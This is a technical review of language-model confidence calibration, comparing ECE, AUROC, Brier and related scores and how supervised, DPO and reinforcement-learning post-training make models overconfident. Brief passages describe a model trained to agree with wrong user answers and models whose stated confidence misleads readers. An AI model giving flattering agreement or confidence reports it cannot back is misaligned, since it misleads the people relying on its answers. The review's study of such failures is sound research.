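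Learning what each label means takes time. If the original forecaster uses a label on *n* days, learning it adds at most 1 + ln *n* to the total squared error. For the hedger's two labels over 1,000 days, this adds at most 0.014 to the Brier score, while removing the calibration error lowers the score by 0.04. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, and the new forecasts keep the benefit of the original's resolution. A forecaster who always says 50% has only one label, and so has no resolution to keep. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score, which includes resolution, is the right test of expertise.

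### A model that reports about 80% every time

Training can unintentionally lead a model to report nearly the same confidence for every question. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 30,000 maths problems to train models to answer correctly and state accurate confidence. With their method, CALIBER, the model states its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. One of the baselines, CoCA-lite, is a simplified version of a published method. With CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence only before it reasons, and is rewarded when that number is close to the share of its sampled answers that are correct.

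On 1,000 held-out problems, the 30-billion-parameter CoCA-lite model and the CALIBER model had nearly the same ECE (0.023 and 0.022) but very different AUROCs (0.508 and 0.797). Ranked by ECE alone, CoCA-lite would place above two other methods with AUROCs above 0.80. CoCA-lite answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, and its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would have gotten by reporting 82.8% confidence on every problem.

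Results on other tests indicate that the constant was about 80.5%. CoCA-lite got 61% of questions right on GPQA (graduate-level science), 62% on TriviaQA and 5% on SimpleQA (short factual questions), with ECEs of 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756. A model that reported 80.5% on every question would have nearly the same ECE and Brier score as CoCA-lite on all four tests. That figure happened to be close to the model's accuracy on the maths problems, but it was about 76 points too high on SimpleQA.

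Finlay and colleagues picked each method's best training checkpoint using the same 1,000 maths problems on which they report results, so every method probably performs somewhat worse on maths than reported. That can't explain the gap between AUROCs of 0.508 and 0.797.

"Faked calibration" describes a score, and there is no sign that the model was trying to look calibrated. The training algorithm samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. If the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the confidence reward hardly varies, so the algorithm has little basis for reinforcing one stated confidence over another. When Finlay and colleagues combined all of CALIBER's rewards from the start, the confidence that the model stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They avoided this by training that part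 of the response first. CoCA-lite may have collapsed for the same reason.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Researchers can also produce near-constant confidence reports by recalibrating reports that contain little information. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 2,000 questions from four datasets. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.170 and an AUROC of 0.510. Platt scaling, fitted to the model's record of right and wrong answers, moved every report to between 0.56 and 0.61, around the model's accuracy of 57.6%. ECE fell to 0.021, and AUROC was 0.481.

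Platt scaling squeezed the smaller model's reports into a narrow range because its stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.510, barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Hedna and colleagues say that such methods achieve a low ECE by destroying information, but here there was hardly any to destroy. On the larger Llama 3.1-8B, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.684, the same procedure lowered ECE from 0.225 to 0.063 while leaving AUROC at 0.677 and reports spread from 0.02 to 0.75.

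A strictly increasing recalibration cannot raise AUROC, because it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. Isotonic regression can produce a curve with flat stretches, which may change AUROC slightly by turning some pairs into ties.

A single strictly increasing curve can't lower AUROC either, so the fall from 0.510 to 0.481 needs another explanation. The most likely one is that Hedna and colleagues fitted five curves, each on 1,600 questions, and applied each to the remaining 400. Pooling the results can change the order of answers adjusted by different curves. Because the signal is so weak, some of the curves may also have sloped downwards.

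The pooled AUROC of 0.510 also hides differences between datasets. AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.61 on three of them but 0.301 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Reversing the confidence ranking for that dataset alone would raise its AUROC to about 0.70, but a recalibration curve can't do this if its only input is the confidence number, because it would also need the dataset the question came from.

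Hedna and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and compared it with the same probability for alternative answers. This signal had an AUROC of 0.694, so it contained information about correctness that the model's stated confidence left out. Their method, SECL, adjusts the model's weights during use to bring stated confidence closer to this signal. On Llama 3.2-3B, it improved both ECE (to 0.050) and AUROC (to 0.587). On Microsoft's Phi 3.5-Mini, it cut ECE by 56%, but AUROC fell from 0.600 to 0.521. The resulting Brier score of 0.251 is worse than the 0.223 that the model would have gotten by stating a constant confidence.

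*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives the clearest example of recalibrating confidence scores that don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Here it had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. An oracle built on Google's Gemma-2-9B was right 22% of the time, but wrote "100" as its confidence on essentially all of 6,000 trials. Its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance. Recalibration fitted on half the trials still cut ECE on the other half from 0.789 to 0.013.

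That success depended on the two halves having the same accuracy. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted the correction on ten secret words and tested it on ten others, ECE was 0.139. The oracle was right about 29% of the time on the first ten words but 15% on the others, so the recalibrated confidence was too high by about 14 percentage points.

### What recalibration does for a decision

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, score confidence by the decisions it would lead to. Imagine a reader who acts on an answer only if the stated confidence *s* is at least some threshold *t*. Acting on a right answer earns 1, acting on a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), and doing nothing earns 0. A reader with a threshold of 50% therefore loses 1 on a wrong answer, and one with a threshold of 90% loses 9. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) for one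 answer:

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under BAS, an answer given at 99% confidence scores 0.99 if right and −3.62 if wrong. An answer given at 20% confidence scores 0.20 if right and −0.02 if wrong. Like the Brier and log scores, BAS is proper.

Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, where it answered 19.4% of questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 68.1% and a BAS of −2.97, far below the zero it would have scored if readers had ignored it. Isotonic recalibration lowered ECE to 1.5% and raised BAS to 0.024 ± 0.007.

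Reporting 19.4% on every question would score about 0.020, and the recalibrated confidence scored hardly any better. Nearly all the gain from recalibration therefore came from no longer misleading readers. That gain matters, because readers who trusted the original numbers would have lost heavily. But a reader who needs more than a 19.4% chance of being right would never act on the constant report. Wu and colleagues recalibrated four other models on SimpleQA, and none scored clearly above a constant report either.

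### Ties and saturated confidence

AUROC can conceal a different failure, in which a model gives almost every answer the same very high confidence. Because a tie counts as half, a model that always writes "100%" gets 0.5, the same as one that writes random numbers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, propose strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which gives ties no credit. If $c_+$ is the confidence in a random right answer and $c_-$ in a random wrong one,

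$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_+ > c_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_+ = c_-), \qquad \text{SPR} = P(c_+ > c_-)$$

A constant report has an SPR of zero.

They applied SPR to models trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it gives when it can see a worked solution. Seeing the solution justifies near-certainty, but the model won't have it in use. After Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained this way on tasks that involve calling software tools, its mean confidence was above 0.99 and its SPR had fallen from 0.396 to 0.085. In a version trained on chemistry questions first, SPR on the tool tasks was 0.000. ECE barely reflected this loss of ranking, at 0.321 in the first version and 0.352 in the second.

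SPR also has a weakness, because it penalizes ties equally whether the reports are coarse or empty. The accurate reporter in the earlier example, who uses only 80% and 20%, has an AUROC of 0.80 and an SPR of 0.64. Adding a tiny random number to each report would break the ties and raise SPR to 0.80 without adding any information. Doing the same to a constant forecaster's reports would raise their SPR from 0 to 0.5. SPR is therefore best read alongside AUROC. Twice the difference between them is the share of pairs that tie, which is 32% here.

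### Measures that would expose faked calibration

The most direct check is to compare the Brier score with the score a constant report would get at the same accuracy. The constant-report score is in the last column of the table.

| Confidence reports | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite, 30B | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
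| CALIBER, 30B | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, as stated | 0.576 | 0.170 | 0.510 | 0.292 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Platt scaling | 0.576 | 0.021 | 0.481 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, as stated | 0.644 | 0.225 | 0.684 | 0.258 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Platt scaling | 0.644 | 0.063 | 0.677 | 0.206 | 0.229 |

Three rows have an ECE below 0.03, but only CALIBER beats the constant report. The stated confidence of Llama 3.1-8B does worse than the constant report before recalibration and better afterwards, as expected if the confidence is informative but badly scaled. It makes sense to recalibrate before concluding that a model's confidence is uninformative.

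Researchers should report AUROC alongside this comparison, together with the share of ties and the range of reported confidence. They should also calculate AUROC within each subject. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of maths and history questions, gets 90% of the maths and 50% of the history right, and reports exactly those figures as its confidence. Its AUROC across both subjects is 0.74 because its reports reflect which subject is harder, but someone who asks only about history would see "50%" every time.

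Another test is to fit any correction on one set of questions and apply it unchanged to another set on which the model's accuracy differs. CoCA-lite's near-constant 80.5% confidence and the Gemma oracle's recalibrated confidence both failed this test, although both had looked well calibrated on familiar material. Informative confidence can also become miscalibrated on new subjects, so failure alone doesn't prove that confidence is uninformative, and AUROC on the new questions matters too.

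The accuracy of the most confident half of a model's answers may be the easiest figure to interpret for someone deciding which answers to use. Torrielli and colleagues calculated it for four activation oracles. At least 90% of the answers in that half were right when confidence was taken from the probabilities an oracle gave to a list of 20 candidate words. But keeping only the most confident answers did not improve accuracy when they used the confidence number the oracle wrote.

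## What does post-training do to the probabilities a model gives its answers?

Large base models usually give well-calibrated probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice test, but their post-trained versions tend to be overconfident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's large base models were calibrated once the prompt included a few worked examples, while its RLHF models put too much probability on the option they rated most likely.

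They also found a simple correction, temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, the correction changes these to about 68% and 11% each.

The same constant largely fixed calibration on several test sets. If RLHF had left the probabilities uninformative, each test set would have needed its own correction to match the model's accuracy on that set. RLHF therefore seems to have exaggerated the differences between the options' probabilities while keeping much of the information in them.

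He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tried the constant temperature on Meta's Llama-2-Chat 70B. It worked fairly well overall, but the best temperature varied a lot between tasks. They got better results by using five examples per task to find the temperature that brought the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

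OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence, a pair of calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The second number is a large error, though it looks small because the plots count all four options of every question, including those the model gives a low probability. GPT-4 got 86% of questions right on the full test. A model with that accuracy that gave 100% to every answer it picked would have an ECE of 0.14 on those answers, but only 0.07 over all four options.

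### Are the probabilities still beliefs?

One objection is that these tests misinterpret a post-trained model's probabilities. A quiz contestant who thinks A is 60% likely and B 40% likely should answer A every time, even though the contestant isn't certain. A base model predicts which letter comes next, so its probabilities can serve as estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. Reward training teaches a model to choose the best answer, so its probability of choosing A no longer tells us how likely A is to be right.

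The formula for the optimal model in preference training shows how this would work. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model faces many questions it can't tell apart. A is right in 60% of them and B in 40%. The starting model gives A a probability of 60%, and A's expected reward is 0.2 higher than B's. Training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where β is the penalty strength. The probability of A rises to 92% if β is 0.1 and to 99% if β is 0.05.

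More generally, if the starting model gives A a calibrated probability *q*, the trained model's odds are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{(2q-1)/\beta}$$

These odds still increase with *q*, so for any β above zero, training keeps the model's answers in the same order and doesn't change resolution or AUROC. It does make the model overconfident, but temperature scaling can undo most of this. With β at 1/3, beliefs of 60%, 75% and 90% become probabilities of 73%, 93% and 99%, and a temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 60%, 74% and 86%. The probabilities for beliefs above 50% all become too close to 100% to tell apart only when β is close to zero.

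The objection is right that overconfident answer probabilities don't prove that a model has lost its estimates of how likely its answers are to be correct. But a program that treats those probabilities as confidence will still make mistakes. The gap between the probabilities and the estimates also comes from the reward, and a reward based on a proper scoring rule would have made the two match. If the model does keep its estimates somewhere else, asking it directly how confident it is ought to reveal them.

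### Six base models and their post-trained versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, examined both answer probabilities and responses to direct questions. They used six pairs of base and post-trained models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Alibaba's Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Google's Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). They also asked whether the overconfidence comes from the training or from the chat template, the set of markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only with the template, so they could not separate the two effects.

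On MMLU, post-training without the template raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. So the training accounts for most of the overconfidence, and the template makes it a little worse.

ECE can't show whether the probabilities also became less informative, but the published accuracies and Brier scores give some evidence. The paper describes the Brier scores as covering all four options, but its numbers fit only if the scores cover just the option the model picked. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy couldn't score above 0.36 if the score were averaged over all four options. If the score covers only the chosen answer, the model would score 0.419 if it were always completely certain, which is almost exactly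 the published figure.

For chosen answers with accuracy *a*, Murphy's identity can be rearranged as

$$a(1-a) - \text{Brier} = \text{resolution} - \text{reliability}$$

The left side is the model's gain over a constant report at the same accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gain was 0.234 − 0.171 = 0.063 before post-training and 0.213 − 0.200 = 0.013 after. Reliability is at least ECE squared, because an average of squares is never below the square of the average. Resolution is therefore at least the gain plus ECE squared. The post-trained figures in the table were measured with the chat template.

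| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Gain over constant, base | Gain over constant, post-trained | Lowest possible resolution, base | Lowest possible resolution, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.048 | −0.048 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
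| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.038 | −0.003 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.053 | −0.173 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.055 | −0.055 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

All six base models gave better probabilities than a constant report of the model's average accuracy. After post-training, only the two Llama models did. The other four models' probabilities, taken at face value, were worse than the constant report.

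The last two columns don't show that resolution fell, because they give only lower limits. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B could still have a resolution of 0.067 if its reliability term were 0.054, which is possible because the table gives only a lower limit of 0.028 for that term. Gemma 3 4B's resolution may not have fallen either, although its probabilities are so close to 100% that any remaining information must lie in very small differences between them.

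The test also seems to have used only 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject, because most of the published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. This test therefore can't distinguish most of the base models from perfectly calibrated ones, and differences of a few hundredths between models mean little. But the rise from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B is far too large to be chance.

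### Asking the models directly

If post-trained models keep calibrated beliefs behind their overconfident choices, asking for those beliefs should help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked models about it in three ways. They measured the probability of "True" when they asked whether the answer was correct, they asked for a percentage, and they asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers from 0 to 1. Because a quarter of the proposed answers were right, always answering 25% would give a Brier score of 0.188.

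By all three measures, each post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base model, with or without the chat template. The percentages were the worst, with average ECE rising from 0.393 in the base models to 0.608 in the post-trained models with the template. These increases count against the view that only the answer probabilities are miscalibrated. The "True" probability is weaker evidence than the percentages, because "True" is itself an answer the model gives, and reward training could sharpen its probability in the same way.

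Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or as supplied by the user. The post-trained models were much more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The table gives average Brier scores for the six models, and the last column gives the average increase in confidence when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

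| Measure | Base model | Post-trained, assistant's answer | Post-trained, user's answer | Added confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.163 | 0.297 | 0.208 | 15.8 |
| Percentage | 0.342 | 0.547 | 0.352 | 18.1 |
| Phrase | 0.288 | 0.433 | 0.181 | 26.8 |

Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's. The effect also appeared on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with 8 to 22 points of added confidence.

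Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as a reason to trust it. But the models didn't choose the answers in the main experiment. The researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including three wrong ones that the model might never have picked. One prompt also asked about "your answer", while the other asked about "the answer". The experiment therefore shows how much a model's confidence depends on being told that an answer is its own, but working out an answer may affect its confidence differently.

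They advise presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This recovered much of the lost calibration without retraining, and the phrases even scored better than the base models' phrases. One result looks too good, though. Qwen3 4B's phrases had a Brier score of 0.060 under the user framing. The model got 73% of the questions right, so giving 73% to its choice and 9% to each of the other options would score 0.111. A score as low as 0.060 takes more knowledge of the answers than the model showed when it took the test.

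### Which stage of training is responsible?

Kadavath and colleagues, the GPT-4 report and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues all compare a base model with a post-trained one, so their results can't show how much of the change comes from preference training.

He and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models after successive training stages. Confidence rose at every stage, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training, whether or not accuracy also rose.

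He and colleagues then ran an experiment without preference data. When a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions, it learns both a format (start with a letter in brackets) and which letter to choose. To separate the two, they fine-tuned Llama 13B to judge whether two questions posted on the website Quora mean the same thing. When the training loss counted only the opening bracket, the model learned the format, and its calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model given worked examples. The model became overconfident on MMLU when the loss counted the letter, with or without the bracket. So a small amount of supervised training on right answers can cause overconfidence, even on a test unrelated to the training task.

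Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, put more of the blame on preference training. They start from preference collapse, a known problem in which a model favours the better answer of a pair more strongly than people do. If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched them would choose A 73% of the time. But a training set usually contains one rater's verdict on each pair, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the model favours the rater's choice more strongly, so training can push the model's preference towards 100%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice tests, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

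Their evidence for this explanation is limited. They studied four models with an ECE between 0.142 and 0.201, and chose them partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, which showed "decent calibration" in their tests. They list one of the four, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised fine-tuning. Vicuna, with an ECE of 0.142, is thus another case of overconfidence without preference training.

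Their repair is more convincing. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions paired with the correct answer letters. On new questions from the same sources, ECE fell to between 0.024 and 0.065, compared with 0.060 to 0.113 for temperature scaling. It also fell on a separate science test. When GPT-4 compared the repaired models' written answers with those of other models, the repaired models did about as well as before. The qualities that make people or judges prefer a model's answers therefore don't seem to depend on overconfidence about answer letters.

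Xiao and colleagues also tried training on calibration error alone. The ECE of their Llama model fell to 0.0002, but the model ended up guessing, like the constant forecaster, and its accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance on a four-option test.

### Supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran the most direct comparison of training methods. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, DPO for another, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the third. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that makes the better answers in each sampled group more likely.

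For classification questions, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the labels. For maths and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probability of "Yes" with that of "No".

Xie and colleagues argue that the methods should affect probabilities differently because they optimise different things. Supervised training uses the same loss as text prediction, so if 70% of similar questions have the answer "yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. GRPO rewards the model for being right, and DPO rewards it for widening the gap between the better and the worse answer, so neither objective keeps the probability at 70%.

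For each benchmark, they also published the model's accuracy in ten equal groups of answers, ordered by confidence. The last column of the table estimates resolution from the spread of those accuracies. All figures are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.038 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.047 |
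| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.039 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.038 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best by every measure. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, although the paper's abstract says they "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which came closer to the near-certainty the model already reported. DPO did lower AUROC, but almost all of the fall came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six benchmarks hardly changed (0.812 before and 0.811 after).

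Resolution stayed the same under GRPO and DPO, even though the models' confidence was near 100% almost everywhere. The starting model shows how this can happen. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, yet its accuracy rose from 65% in the lowest of those nine to 99.7% in the highest. Its confidence still separated answers likely to be right from doubtful ones, but by amounts too small to survive rounding. This fits the formula for reward training above, in which confidence values bunch up near certainty but keep their order.

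Information in that form is hard to use. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to just 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% for the supervised version. With the supervised version, a developer could therefore set the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

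This experiment isolates the effect of the DPO loss but doesn't test the effect of human preferences. The preferred answer in each pair was correct, and the rejected answer was either a wrong label or, for maths and trivia questions, an empty reply. Human raters, by contrast, choose between complete answers and often can't tell which is right. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the baseline would include any loss of resolution from that training.

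Xie and colleagues' results for supervised fine-tuning seem to contradict those of He and colleagues, who found that it makes models overconfident. Differences in training data probably explain this. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of questions they tested, and included examples in which the model had to judge its own right and wrong answers. Their gain in resolution came mainly from the two trivia benchmarks, where they measured confidence by self-judgment. He and colleagues trained on one narrow task and tested on another. The supervised loss rewards calibrated probabilities on questions like those in the training set, but doesn't guarantee them on other questions.

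### Checkable rewards and rewards for flattery

Models can become overconfident even when their training uses no human judgments. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. They tested the model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sampled eight solutions to each. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ordinary ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so they also measured calibration error only in the confidence ranges where the model was overconfident. That error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

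The paper defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A long solution is very unlikely to have a product as high as 0.88, so the plotted values probably come from an average or from a shorter stretch of text. Confidence clearly rises either way, but the levels aren't comparable with those from multiple-choice tests.

If a correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and nothing rewards variety, a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns as much as one that puts it all on a single correct solution. This leaves a gap in the proof Ma and colleagues offer that this kind of training leads to overconfidence. They say every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct solution, but that is only one of the optimal outcomes. A better explanation is that, on problems where the model can't be sure, always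 giving the most likely answer earns more reward than giving each answer as often as it is right.

They also prove that if an overconfident model is usually more confident when it is right, changes that improve its accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. Two earlier methods that added a calibration goal to the reward improved calibration but somewhat reduced accuracy. This section does not cover rewards that avoid this trade-off.

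A reward for agreeing with users had much less effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to accept wrong answers planted in the prompt. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting and earned 0.2 for hedging, with up to half a point more for words that sound certain. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. A difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment didn't detect the collapse described in the title.

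The training may have been too weak. In a check beforehand, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo attributes this to earlier instruction tuning, so the "base model" in the comparison was probably already post-trained. But the result is also a reason not to assume that rewarding a model for sounding certain will always change the probabilities it gives A, B, C and D. Leng and colleagues describe a bias in reward models towards high stated confidence. That bias might affect what a model writes about its confidence much more than how it divides probability among the options.

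These experiments make it hard to single out preference training as the cause of higher confidence. Confidence rose after preference training in tests by He and colleagues, but it also rose after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning without raters. All three methods teach a model to commit to one answer. None of the experiments measures a current model's resolution before and after training on real human comparisons.

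### What developers publish

The companies that train the largest models could run that test, since they have every intermediate version. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. The review was illustrative rather than complete, and the researchers say they may have missed isolated cases.

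Most of those benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, and developers can read the model's probabilities. They could therefore publish ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for the base model and after each later training stage with little extra work. GPT-4's two plots from 2023 are still the exception. They show only ECE, and OpenAI has since replaced that model.

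## Does stated confidence carry less information after preference training?

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that preference-trained models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They asked each model to give an answer and the probability that it was correct in the same reply. They estimated the answer probability by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one came up.

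The table gives their results on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The last two columns are Brier scores after temperature scaling, which removes some of the calibration error.

| Model | ECE, answer probability | ECE, stated confidence | Rescaled Brier, answer probability | Rescaled Brier, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
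| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.156 | 0.186 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE for all five models, but after rescaling it had the worse Brier score for four of them. Either it separated right answers from wrong ones less well, or the answers it was attached to were less accurate. Accuracy could differ because the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single answer.

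On the other two test sets, stated confidence usually had the better rescaled Brier score too, but that doesn't prove it was more informative. When all ten samples agree, the answer probability is exactly 100%, and temperature scaling can't lower it. Models often repeat the same wrong answer on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, so the rescaled answer probabilities stayed badly calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) similarly points out that in such comparisons, ECE treats a score as the probability of being correct, which a token score may not be.

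Tian and colleagues also found that asking for several guesses improves calibration. When ChatGPT gave four guesses with a probability for each, its ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Its rescaled Brier score fell only from 0.214 to 0.209, so asking for more guesses mostly corrected the scale of the probabilities.

All five models had already been through preference training, so these results don't show what that training changed.

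### The same models before and after

Leng and colleagues first compared two published pairs of models, each with a supervised version and a preference-trained version. One pair used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and the other used DPO. They tested the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. The supervised models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained models gave most of their answers scores near the top of the scale.

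This narrowing doesn't show whether information was lost, because a model could raise all its scores without changing their order. The researchers' own training runs give better evidence. They trained supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO in two ways, using about 20,000 prompts. In ordinary PPO, no prompt asked for confidence. In the other version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the reward model judged the whole reply, including the score.

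They tested every version on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 12 tests per model. The table averages their results. PPO-M and PPO-C are repairs described below.

| Version | Llama3-8B, ECE | Llama3-8B, AUROC | Mistral-7B, ECE | Mistral-7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| PPO with confidence scores | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
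| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC, but their full results only weakly support this. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 tests and AUROC fell in 15, not far from the 12 expected by chance. On average, ECE fell for Llama and stayed the same for Mistral.

The effect is clearer when the reward model receives the scores. In that case, AUROC fell in 20 of the 24 tests, and Llama's average dropped from 0.560 to 0.522. In three of Llama's tests, AUROC was exactly 0.5 and accuracy plus ECE equaled 1, which are the figures a model would get by writing "10" after every answer.

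These results need some caution. The supervised models' confidence was already close to uninformative, so preference training could remove little information. The paper also gives no error margins, and differences of one or two hundredths, such as Mistral's average fall of 0.015, could easily be chance.

### Why AUROC shows the loss and ECE does not

Llama's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how misleading ECE can be. With step-by-step reasoning, ordinary PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. The model was close to certain about nearly everything before and after training, so ECE fell only because accuracy rose, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment. AUROC stayed near chance (0.514 before and 0.523 after).

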